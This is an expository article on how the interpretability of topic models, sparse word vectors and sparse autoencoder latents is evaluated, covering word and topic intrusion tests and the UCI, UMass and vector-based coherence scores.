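# Word Intrusion Tests and Coherence Metrics: From Topic Models and Sparse Word Vectors to Transformer Dictionaries

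## Topics, word vectors and dictionary latents

Word intrusion tests and coherence metrics test whether the parts of a statistical model of text make sense to people. Training produces hundreds or thousands of these parts, none of them designed by a person. To interpret a part, someone looks at the items on which it is strongest, usually a short list of words, and guesses what they have in common. In a word intrusion test, an experimenter adds an unrelated word to the list and asks readers to find it. If they find it reliably, the other words presumably belong together. A coherence metric replaces the reader with a formula, typically one that counts how often the listed words occur together in a large body of text.

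Researchers first ran the intrusion test on topic models in 2009, then on word vectors, and in the 2020s on sparse autoencoders, which decompose a language model's internal activations. They could reuse the test because all three kinds of model have much the same mathematical form.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

A topic model describes each document in a collection as a mixture of topics. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) proposed the version that became standard, *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (LDA). A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary. A topic about genetics, for example, gives "gene" and "DNA" a high probability and "theatre" next to none. All documents share the same topics, in different proportions.

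The model rests on an imaginary account of how a document comes about:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions, $\theta$, from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution whose outcomes are themselves lists of proportions).
2. For each word position, draw one topic according to $\theta$, then draw one word from that topic's distribution.

Word order plays no part. If $\beta_{kw}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$, the chance of meeting $w$ at any position in document $d$ is a weighted sum over the topics:

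$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

Fitting the model means inferring, from the observed words, the topics and proportions that probably produced them. Computing an exact answer is infeasible because the number of ways to assign words to topics grows exponentially, so the algorithms approximate it. Users of basic LDA have to choose the number of topics beforehand.

Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. For an article on how many genes an organism needs to survive, the model put nearly all the weight on a handful of topics. The most probable words in one topic included "human", "genome", "dna", "genetic" and "genes", and those in another included "computer", "models", "information" and "data". The algorithm had no information about subjects, and the articles had no labels. A person named the first topic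 "Genetics" after reading its fifteen most probable words.

Such lists are not always so clean. In the 2003 paper, Blei and colleagues printed four topics from a 100-topic model of 16,000 Associated Press articles. The one they named "Education" begins with "school", "students", "schools", "education" and "teachers", but its top fifteen words also include "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti". Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy were Haitian heads of state. The model apparently mixed some Haitian politics into its school topic, and nothing in the mathematics identifies that as a mistake.

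What the mathematics does measure is fit. The usual procedure is to keep back some documents, fit the model to the rest, and compute how probable the model makes the documents it was not fitted to: the held-out likelihood. Blei and colleagues kept back 10 per cent of two collections, one of scientific abstracts about the worm *C. elegans* and one of Associated Press articles, and reported the result as perplexity:

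$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left\{-\,\frac{\sum_d \log p(\mathbf{w}_d)}{\sum_d N_d}\right\}$$

Here $p(\mathbf{w}_d)$ is the probability of all the words in held-out document $d$, and $N_d$ is the number of those words. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every held-out word a probability of one in a thousand would have a perplexity of 1,000.

Perplexity on new documents is good at detecting a model that has merely memorised its training documents. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing, LDA's predecessor, had an uncorrected perplexity of 7,052 on the Associated Press articles with two topics and about 13 million with 200. The increase occurred because, with more topics, a new document was more likely to contain a word to which the model gave almost no probability. LDA did not have this problem, and its perplexity was lower than that of the rival models even after they were corrected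 for overfitting. Perplexity can be computed without anyone inspecting the topics.

### Dense and sparse word vectors

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that stands for one word. The methods that produce word vectors start from the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. The widely used program word2vec goes through a corpus and adjusts the vectors so that a word and its actual neighbours have a large dot product, and randomly paired words a small one. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this leads. They set the derivative of word2vec's objective to zero and found that, for a word vector $w$ and a context vector $c$, the best dot product is

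$$w \cdot c = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k, \qquad \text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

where $k$ is the number of random pairs per real pair. PMI, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. It is zero for words that meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and $\log 8$ for words that meet eight times as often. (Several coherence scores use the same quantity.) So word2vec in effect compresses an enormous table of PMI values, one row per word and one column per context, into two much thinner matrices. With only a few hundred dimensions the match is approximate, and closer for frequent pairs.

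These vectors are useful as wholes, but their individual dimensions are hard to interpret. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) took a few random words, found the dimensions on which each had its largest absolute values, and listed the words that scored highest on those dimensions. For "mathematics", one GloVe dimension gave "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational" and another gave "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses". A word2vec dimension gave "leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info, booker".

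There is a good reason to expect such lists. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, pointed out that the objectives of word2vec and GloVe depend on the context matrix $U$ and the word matrix $V$ only through their product. For any invertible matrix $C$,

$$UV = (UC^{-1})(CV)$$

so $CV$ fits the corpus exactly as well as $V$ does. In 300 dimensions, $C$ has 90,000 entries to vary. Many of these changes stretch the space and alter the similarities between words, but rotations leave even the similarities alone. Training starts from random numbers, and each run therefore ends in a different orientation, as *Word Embeddings* (2020) illustrates with two runs on the same corpus.

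Rotating the axes of a word vector space can make its dimensions harder for a reader to interpret. For example, two unrelated words at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a dimension to themselves. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the words' coordinates become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The angle between the words stays the same, but each dimension now mixes both words.

Sparse word vectors take away most of this freedom. In a sparse vector only a few of the numbers differ from zero, and the usual way to get one is to penalise the sum of the absolute values, the L1 norm. In the toy case that sum is 1 for each word before the turn and 1.41 after it, so the penalty favours the orientation in which each word has its own dimension. A 2015 method by Faruqui and colleagues, which Subramanian and colleagues took as their main comparison, rebuilds each dense vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ from a sparse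 vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ and a shared dictionary $\mathbf{D}$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{a}_i\mathbf{D}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{a}_i\|_1 + \tau\|\mathbf{D}\|_2^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second enforces sparsity, and the third keeps the dictionary entries from growing. SPINE does something similar, using a small neural network to turn 300 dense dimensions into 1,000 sparse ones, each with a value between 0 and 1.

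Subramanian and colleagues also gave a psychological argument for sparse, non-negative vectors. When psychologists ask people to describe a thing, people name a few properties it has. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its weather and bridges, but hardly its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

SPINE's dimensions for "mathematics" include one that lists "theorem, mathematical, mathematician, equations". In the same comparison, one of the dimensions from Faruqui's method lists "standardized, wb, broadcasting, abc, motorway". Sparsity alone does not guarantee a readable list, because a penalty can select one set of axes from the many that fit equally well, and people may still be unable to interpret those axes.

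### Sparse autoencoders

The transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers, called activations, and recomputes that vector at each layer. Older word vectors are the same wherever the word occurs, but a token's activations also depend on its context, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about a river and another in a loan contract.

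Single neurons in these networks are about as hard to read as single dimensions of GloVe. Anthropic's post *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The rotation argument does not fully explain this, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at once. On this view the readable units are directions, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that looking for them is the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning.

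A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network for solving it. The encoder maps an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ to a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}$, and the decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from it. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026):

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

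The function $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and each column, together with its activation on every input, is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", which implies that they mean something. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer, expanding 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, according to Anthropic's abstract.

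The classic loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

If an SAE with more latents than input dimensions were trained only to minimize reconstruction error, it could copy its input perfectly while using a great many latents at once. The penalty discourages this, but it would keep every latent at zero if it were the only term in the loss. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the penalty is still needed with a ReLU because small positive values pass through it.

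Another design, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity term. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used TopK with $k = 32$. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, for 10 billion tokens, using only the mean squared error as the loss. This kind of training does not change the language model.

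To interpret a latent, a researcher runs a lot of text through the language model and the SAE and collects the passages where the latent is most active. Paulo and Belrose presented whole passages with the active tokens highlighted, because many latents fire on several tokens in a passage, sometimes adjacent ones.

### The common form

In all three cases a large data matrix is approximately the product of two others:

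$$X \approx A\,D$$

Each row of $X$ is one item to describe, the corresponding row of $A$ holds its coefficients, and the rows of $D$ form the dictionary. In LDA, a document's expected word frequencies are a linear mixture of topics. An SAE's reconstruction is likewise a linear mixture of directions, apart from a constant offset. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) makes this comparison and argues that the two methods are even more closely related.

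| | Topic model (LDA) | Sparse word vectors | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of the data | document, as word counts | word, as a dense vector | token in context, as an activation vector |
| Component | topic | dimension | latent |
| Coefficients | topic proportions | values of the sparse vector | activations |
| Dictionary entry | distribution over words | direction among dense vectors | direction among activations |
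| Items a person reads | most probable words | words with the highest values | passages with the strongest activation |
| Measure of fit | held-out likelihood, perplexity | reconstruction error | reconstruction error |

The top words that people read for a topic are the largest entries in its row of the dictionary, so they are part of the fitted model. A latent's dictionary entry is a direction with no words attached, and the top passages that people read for it come from its column of coefficients. The list of passages therefore changes with the text someone chooses to run through the network, even though the latent stays the same.

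### Fit, meaning and the missing answer key

Each of these training objectives rewards fit, and sometimes sparsity, but none includes a term for whether a person can understand the result. In a 2003 footnote, Blei and colleagues wrote that they called their hidden variables "topics" to suit intuition and made "no epistemological claims" about them beyond their use in representing probability distributions. In 2012, Blei saw "no technical reason to suppose" that held-out accuracy goes with easier interpretation, and experiments had already shown that models with higher held-out accuracy are not always easier to interpret.

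The components can't be checked against right answers, because there is no list of the true topics of *Science* or the true latents of a language model. Word vectors do have benchmarks, in which people have judged how similar pairs of words are, but these can't be used to evaluate single dimensions. The usual score depends only on the angles between vectors, and a rotation preserves every angle while it mixes the dimensions.

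People also use the models for different purposes: a topic model to understand a corpus, and an SAE to understand a network. If a topic's word list looks doubtful, the reader can check the documents in which that topic has the largest share. For an SAE, text passages are only indirect evidence about the network, because they show when a latent is active but not whether or how the network uses the corresponding direction. Poor fit also has different consequences. A historian who finds three good topics in a newspaper archive can ignore the articles that the model describes badly. In an SAE, whatever the reconstruction leaves out is network activity that no latent accounts for, and it may be the part that produced the behaviour under study.

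## The intrusion experiments of 2009

In *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models*, Wallach, Murray and colleagues (2009) described the two usual ways of evaluating a topic model at the time. One was to measure held-out likelihood, and the other was to measure the model's performance on a further task, such as document classification or information retrieval. Such outside tasks had a long history, and psychologists had already used standardised exams and judgments of synonymy to test latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of topic models.

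Perplexity is calculated from held-out likelihood, which researchers have to estimate because computing it exactly is infeasible, as is fitting the model exactly. Wallach and colleagues compared the estimators on synthetic and real text and concluded that the ones in common use were unlikely to be accurate. *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024) points out that different kinds of topic model also use different approximations, which makes it hard to compare them fairly.

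Papers also printed examples, such as tables of top words or, in Blei and colleagues' case, a news story about the Hearst Foundation with its words coloured by topic. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) objected that researchers presented topics as meaningful in this way but never measured whether they were. Likelihood and outside tasks couldn't measure this, because neither involves looking at the topics. So they designed two tasks to measure it with human participants. Their conference slides listed the goals for the experiment as "quick", "fun" and "consistent".

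### Finding the word that does not belong

In the word intrusion task, a rater sees six words and picks the one that is out of place. To make an item, Chang and colleagues

1. chose a topic at random from a fitted model and took its five most probable words,
2. chose an intruder at random from the words with a low probability in that topic but a high probability in some other topic, and
3. shuffled the six words.

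"Reading Tea Leaves" gives an example with the topic words "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow" and the intruder "apple", which most people spot at once. In the set "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", any word could be the intruder, so people have to guess.

The intruder must be improbable in the topic being tested and probable in some other topic. If it were probable in a topic about animals, for example, it might well be another animal, and raters would miss it even though the topic was good. If it were improbable in every topic, it would tend to be a rare word. Raters could then reject it for its rarity, even when the other five words had nothing in common, and a bad topic would get a good score. The first condition reduces the risk of a related intruder but doesn't remove it, since two words can be close in meaning and still belong to different topics.

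Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from the articles before fitting the models, because raters in early trials had needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge. They asked raters to go by meaning and ignore spelling and grammar. After answering, raters could view the "correct" answer, presented as another user's response. This was meant to make the task more engaging, and in small experiments it did not bias the answers.

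The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of raters who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP}_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right)$$

Here $\omega_k^m$ is the intruder inserted into topic $k$ of model $m$, $i_{k,s}^m$ is the word that rater $s$ picked, and $S$ is the number of raters. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the rater picked the intruder and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight raters find the intruder, model precision is 7/8 = 0.875. Raters who guess at random are right one time in six, which gives an average precision of about 0.17.

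One topic that LDA found in the *New York Times* had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight raters picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. At most one rater can have found the real intruder, so the topic's precision was no higher than 0.125, slightly below the average for guessing. Yet the raters were clearly not guessing. They agreed almost unanimously, and they had found a real fault in the topic, since "taxis" does not belong with the four political words.

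Model precision alone can't distinguish this topic from a set of unrelated words. Eight raters guessing at random will score 0 or 0.125 about 60 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least seven of them will choose "taxis" is about one in 40,000. Finding out what is wrong with a low-scoring topic therefore requires looking at which words the raters chose. The topics with high precision included one with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting".

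The six words shown for a topic, including the intruder, varied slightly between raters, as *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014), which reused the data, noted. This variation makes a topic's score depend less on any single choice of intruder.

### Finding the topic that does not belong

Word intrusion tests only the topics. The second task, topic intrusion, tests the topic proportions the model assigns to each document, which could be poor even if every topic made sense. The rater sees a document's title and first 500 characters, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in that document. The fourth is an intruder, chosen at random from the topics with low shares in it, and the rater has to find it.

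The raters saw far less text than the model, which used the whole document. Chang and colleagues limited the text to save time. They argued that newspaper and encyclopaedia articles usually give an overview in their opening sentences, and that people who search a collection by topic also see little more than a title and an abstract.

They could have counted correct answers again, but some wrong answers are worse than others. A rater who rejects a topic that makes up half of the document disagrees with the model more seriously than one who rejects a minor topic. The topic log odds take this into account:

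$$\text{TLO}_d^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log\hat\theta^m_{d,*} - \log\hat\theta^m_{d,j_s}\right)$$

The first term is the logarithm of the true intruder's share in document $d$, and the second is the logarithm of the share of the topic that rater $s$ chose. In the example from the talk, the intruder has a share of 0.05. A rater who finds it contributes $\log(0.05/0.05) = 0$, the highest possible value. A rater who picks a topic with a share of 0.15 contributes $\log(0.05/0.15) = -1.1$, and one who picks a topic with a share of 0.5 contributes $-2.3$. If six of eight raters find the intruder, one makes the first mistake and one makes the second, the document's topic log odds are $(-1.1-2.3)/8$, or about $-0.43$.

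The same mistake can lower one model's score more than another's, because the score also depends on how small a share the model gives the intruder. If the intruder had a share of 0.001 instead of 0.05, picking the topic that makes up half the document would contribute $-6.2$ instead of $-2.3$.

### Three models, two collections

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) treats the topic proportions of each training document as free parameters. In LDA, the proportions of different topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM), a later variant of LDA, draws the proportions from a distribution that allows correlations between topics, so an article with a lot of genetics can be more likely to also contain some medicine.

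They fitted each model to two collections, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. One was 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, with about a million words and a vocabulary of 8,269. The other was 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with three million words and a vocabulary of 15,273. They removed common function words and words that occurred in fewer than five documents from both collections, trained on 80 per cent of the documents and kept the rest for testing.

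The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for a fee. Eight workers did each job, which had ten items and paid 7 to 15 cents. The experiments had 18 conditions, combining three models, three topic counts and two collections. According to the slides, the workers saw 50 topics and 100 documents from each condition. But Lau and colleagues counted 900 topics per collection in the data, which would be every topic from every model.

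Chang and colleagues used the same approximation for all three models on the held-out documents. They estimated each document's topic proportions and then computed the probability of its words from those proportions. Because the document's own words helped set the proportions used to predict them, all three models' scores are probably somewhat inflated. Chang and colleagues also smoothed pLSI's proportions, and its scores are close to those of the other two models.

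### Likelihood and human judgment side by side

The first number in each cell of the table is the average log probability of a held-out word, where closer to zero is better. The second is the predictive rank, where lower is better. To compute it, Chang and colleagues sorted the whole vocabulary by the probability the model gave each word in a document, then averaged the positions of the words that actually occurred there. Bold type marks the best likelihood in each row. The last two rows describe the human results in words because Chang and colleagues published them mainly as plots.

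| | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 topics | **−7.3214** / 784 | −7.3335 / 789 | −7.3384 / 796 |
| *New York Times*, 100 topics | −7.2761 / 778 | **−7.2647** / 762 | −7.2834 / 785 |
| *New York Times*, 150 topics | −7.2477 / 777 | −7.2467 / 756 | **−7.2382** / 770 |
| Wikipedia, 50 topics | **−7.5257** / 962 | −7.5332 / 937 | −7.5378 / 976 |
| Wikipedia, 100 topics | −7.4629 / 936 | **−7.4385** / 880 | −7.4748 / 952 |
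| Wikipedia, 150 topics | −7.4266 / 930 | **−7.3872** / 852 | −7.4355 / 945 |
| Word intrusion (model precision) | best in most cases | worst | worse with more topics |
| Topic intrusion (topic log odds) | generally better than CTM | worst | generally better than CTM |

Chang and colleagues reported that CTM predicted best in most cases, followed by LDA. This is true of the ranks, where CTM leads in five rows out of six, but on likelihood it leads in only three. The differences are also small. The widest gap between two models with the same number of topics, between CTM and pLSI on Wikipedia with 150 topics, is about 5 per cent in the probability of a typical word. On the *New York Times* with 150 topics, LDA and CTM differ by a tenth of a per cent.

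CTM did worst in the human evaluation. In the plot of average model precision against likelihood, the vertical axis runs from about 0.65 to 0.80, and *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) puts the figure for LDA at roughly 0.8. These values are far above the 0.17 expected from guessing. The experiment was therefore also encouraging for topic models, since people who knew nothing about the model could usually tell which word it had not put in the topic.

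For pLSI, precision fell as the number of topics grew, and Chang and colleagues suspected overfitting. They also checked whether properties of the words could explain the scores. Topics whose words have many dictionary senses tended to have lower precision, with a rank correlation of −0.235. A standard measure of similarity in meaning, computed from the lexical database WordNet, had a correlation of only 0.109 with precision, so it would have been a poor substitute for the raters.

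In topic intrusion, documents on one narrow subject were the easiest. With 50 LDA topics, the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, had topic log odds close to zero. The article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, was at the bottom of the scale. Raters saw different main themes in it than the ones the model assigned.

### Does better likelihood mean worse topics?

In their abstract, Chang and colleagues wrote that models with better held-out likelihood "may infer less semantically meaningful topics". Their discussion section goes further and describes the traditional metrics as negatively correlated with the human measures. Later authors mostly repeated the stronger version. Lau and colleagues, for instance, wrote that perplexity correlates negatively with interpretability. (Taken literally, this would be the opposite finding, since low perplexity means a good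 fit. They evidently meant that better-fitting models had less interpretable topics.)

The case for a negative correlation rests largely on one figure, in which Chang and colleagues plotted the human scores against likelihood and drew a separate regression line for each model. The lines for word intrusion slope downward, but each has only three points, one for each number of topics, and a line through three random points slopes downward half the time. Likelihood also rose with the number of topics for every model on both collections, so within a single model the data can't separate the effect of better likelihood from the effect of more topics. Chang and colleagues themselves suggested that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained.

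More topics could also make the test itself harder. A model with 150 topics may divide sport into several topics, while a model with 50 has only one. An intruder from one sports topic is then hard to spot among the top words of another, even if both topics are coherent. To isolate the effect of likelihood, an experimenter would have to fix the number of topics and vary the fit another way, such as by changing the settings of the Dirichlet distribution or the fitting algorithm. Chang and colleagues listed the influence of both as future work.

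The topic intrusion results give less support to a general rule that scores fall as likelihood rises. For LDA and pLSI, the topic log odds hardly changed as the number of topics grew, although likelihood improved with each increase. Only CTM's log odds fell as its likelihood rose.

Comparisons between models with the same number of topics are better evidence because they rule out the number of topics as the cause. CTM had the best likelihood on both collections at 100 topics and on Wikipedia at 150, yet its topics generally did worst with the raters. This result most directly contradicts the assumption that a better fit brings better topics. There was less conflict at 50 topics, where LDA, the model that usually did best in word intrusion, also had the best likelihood on both collections.

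Chang and colleagues offered a possible explanation for CTM's poor results that has little to do with coherence. CTM models correlations between topics, so an intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one under test. Lau and colleagues later found items in the data with this problem. In "census, ethnic, female, male, population, village", the intruder was "village", and precision was only 0.25. The opposite error also occurred. All the raters found the intruder in "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", presumably because "unionist" was so unlike the other words, even though those words have no clear theme.

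Lau and colleagues also collected evidence on how much these flaws matter. They removed the intruders and asked new raters to score each topic's coherence on a three-point scale. For individual topics, the ratings correlated only moderately with model precision, at about 0.65. When they averaged each model's scores over its topics, the correlation across the nine models was 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.92 on the *New York Times*. The new raters never saw an intruder, so badly chosen intruders probably don't explain most of the differences between models in word intrusion.

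No such check exists for topic intrusion, where the scoring may have put CTM at a disadvantage. In LDA and pLSI, Chang and colleagues in effect added one imaginary word to every topic in every document. With 50 topics, no topic could have a share much below 0.006 in a *New York Times* article that had about 120 words left after filtering. CTM has no such minimum. If it gave its low-ranking topics smaller shares, it could have had the worst topic log odds even if raters made the same mistakes with all three models. Chang and colleagues did not report how often raters found the intruding topic, which would have settled whether the scoring was responsible.

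Eight raters per topic is also a small sample. If the true chance of finding an intruder is 0.75, the score from eight raters has a standard error of about 0.15, as large as the whole range of the model averages. Averages over 50 topics are much more precise, with a standard error of at least 0.02, and more if the topics differ in difficulty. At that precision, CTM's overall deficit could well be real, but neighbouring points in the plot could easily switch order if the experiment were repeated. Chang and colleagues gave no significance tests for the differences, and Hoyle and colleagues later calculated that such a study needs at least fifteen raters per topic.

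The experiments therefore show that a model with better held-out likelihood need not have more coherent topics, and in several of the comparisons it had less coherent ones. They do not establish that improving likelihood makes topics worse, or that likelihood and coherence are negatively related in topic models generally. Even so, the result undermined the usual practice of choosing between models by held-out likelihood. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders face a similar question about whether lower reconstruction error means more coherent features.

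It is easy to see mathematically how fit and coherence can come apart. The probability of a word in a document depends on the topics and the proportions only through their weighted sum. Suppose a collection has one topic about cooking and one about football, and each topic makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of every document. Now replace them with two blends:

$$A' = 0.8\,A + 0.2\,B, \qquad B' = 0.2\,A + 0.8\,B$$

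A document that was 80 per cent cooking and 20 per cent football now consists entirely of $A'$, and one that was half and half remains half and half. With the proportions adjusted in this way, every word in every document has the same probability as before, so the likelihood of the words given the proportions is unchanged. But a football word with a probability of 0.10 in the old football topic now has 0.02 from that source in the cooking topic, which may be enough to put it among the top words, where a rater would notice it immediately. Word vectors can be rotated in a similar way, but topics have less freedom because probabilities can't be negative, which rules out most blends.

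Likelihood also depends on the whole vocabulary, while a rater sees only five of a topic's words. Adjusting the probabilities of thousands of lower-ranked words can improve a model's fit without changing what raters see.

Chang and colleagues recommended choosing models by how well they perform in real tasks instead of optimising likelihood. They also suggested building models that optimise the human measures directly, either by bringing human judgments into training or by creating "a computational proxy that simulates human judgments". The proxy was attractive because every new model, and every change in the number of topics, would otherwise need a new group of raters.

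## Coherence scores computed from word counts, 2010 to 2015

In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, published the year after the intrusion experiments, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) proposed replacing human raters with a formula. Formulas that agreed well with human assessors had already made large-scale evaluation possible in machine translation. A formula for topics would have to score lists of words as people would, so they first collected people's judgments of such lists.

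### Pointwise mutual information and the three-point scale

Newman and colleagues fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books and picked 237 of the topics at random. Nine people read the ten most probable words of each topic and rated it from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). Under the guidelines, a topic was useful if a person could easily label it and imagine using it in a search interface. All nine raters gave a 3 to "steam, engine, valve, cylinder, pressure, piston, boiler, air, pump, pipe" and a 1 to "soon, short, longer, carried, rest, turned, raised, filled, turn, allowed".

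Unlike the choice of an intruder, a rating is never right or wrong, and people may differ in what they count as coherent.

Newman and colleagues tried fifteen ways of predicting the ratings. Nine used WordNet, four used Wikipedia and two used Google. The most consistent was also one of the simplest, the average PMI over all pairs of a topic's $N$ top words:

$$C_{\text{UCI}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\log\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}$$

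Later researchers call this the UCI score, after the University of California, Irvine. The probabilities come from a reference corpus, here about a billion words of English Wikipedia. Newman and colleagues moved a ten-word window through the text one word at a time. $P(w_i)$ is the share of windows that contain word $w_i$, and $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the share that contain both words. A topic's ten top words form 45 such pairs.

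The rank correlation between this score and the average human rating was 0.77 on both collections. When Newman and colleagues compared each rater with the average of the other eight, they got 0.73 for news and 0.78 for books, so PMI predicted the group's average rating about as well as one more rater would have. They regarded the agreement between raters as the upper bound for the task, but a formula can exceed it because one person's ratings are noisier than a group average.

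The other methods were less dependable. One of the Google methods searched for all ten words at once and counted how often they appeared in the titles of the first 100 results. Its correlation was 0.80 for news but only 0.51 for books. On the news topics, the correlation for one WordNet measure rose from −0.29 to 0.34 when Newman and colleagues used the mean of the pair scores instead of the median. WordNet contains few proper names, which are common in news.

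### The UMass score and the training documents

In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (2011), Mimno, Wallach and colleagues wanted a score that needed no outside corpus. They worked with 300,000 grant and journal abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health. Two experts on neurological disorders examined 148 topics from a 500-topic model, using each topic's thirty most probable words and its typical grants, papers and journals. The experts judged 90 topics good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad.

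The most common fault, which affected 23 topics, was what the experts called chaining. In a topic that begins "acids", "fatty", "nucleic", each word has some link to the others, but only through "acids". Fatty acids and nucleic acids are different subjects. Mimno and colleagues reasoned that "fatty" and "nucleic" would seldom occur in the same abstract, so that document counts should expose the problem. Their score, named UMass after the University of Massachusetts, is

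$$C_{\text{UMass}} = \sum_{m=2}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{m-1}\log\frac{D(v_m,v_l)+1}{D(v_l)}$$

Here $v_1,\dots,v_M$ are the top words in order of probability, $D(v)$ is the number of training documents that contain $v$, and $D(v,v')$ is the number that contain both words. Each term is roughly the log probability that a document with the higher-ranked word also contains the lower-ranked one. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Scores are normally negative, and those closer to zero are better.

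One low-scoring topic mixed words about ageing with words about blood diseases. "Aging" occurred in 487 documents, and 53 of them also contained "lifespan", so that pair contributes log(54/487) = −2.2. None contained "globin", so that pair contributes log(1/487) = −6.2. The formula also depends on how common the higher-ranked word is, so a pair that never occurs together can score higher than one that does. "Human" occurred in 4,347 documents, five of which also contained "hb", and that pair contributes −6.6. "Globin" occurred in only 39 documents, none of which contained "longevity", and that pair contributes −3.7.

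Despite this, the UMass score agreed well with the experts. A randomly chosen good topic had an 87 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen intermediate or bad one. The figure was 64 per cent for PMI and 79 per cent for the number of words assigned to a topic, since small topics tended to be bad. Of the twenty topics with the lowest UMass scores, the experts had called fifteen bad and one good. The twenty highest included one bad topic, which combined "cortex" and "fmri". These words often occur together because researchers use fMRI to scan the cortex, but the experts considered them distinct concepts.

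Mimno and colleagues also gave the topics to ten other experts as a word intrusion test, and accuracy in finding the intruder predicted bad topics less well than either the UMass score or topic size. Chained topics were part of the reason. One list joined words about cannabis with "cxcr4" and "sdf1", which are unrelated to cannabis and appeared only because of the word "receptor", yet eight of the ten experts found the intruder, "virus". This test was probably easier than the 2009 test, however, because Mimno and colleagues drew intruders at random from the whole corpus, without requiring them to be prominent in another topic.

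### Comparing the company words keep

Words can be related without often appearing together. Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*, gave the example of two competing car brands. Few texts mention both, but each brand often occurs near words such as "road" and "speed".

In *Evaluating Topic Coherence Using Distributional Semantics* (2013), Aletras and Stevenson scored a topic by the average cosine similarity between vectors representing its top words. Each entry in a word's vector measured how strongly the word was associated with a context word, using PMI computed from how often the two appeared within five words of each other in Wikipedia. They squared the PMI values to give strong associations more weight.

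Ambiguous words caused trouble when the set of context words was large. For instance, "coast" was strongly associated with "ivory", because of the country Ivory Coast, but "beach" and "sea" were not. Aletras and Stevenson got better results when they used only the topic's own ten words as context, so each vector had ten entries.

Aletras and Stevenson tested the scores on 300 topics, 100 each from *New York Times* articles, newsgroup messages and genomics papers. University staff and students rated the topics on the same three-point scale. The vector score had rank correlations of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.80 with the ratings, compared with 0.71, 0.73 and 0.73 for the UCI score. The UMass correlations were −0.39, 0.34 and −0.40, so in the news and genomics collections, topics that people rated higher tended to get worse UMass scores.

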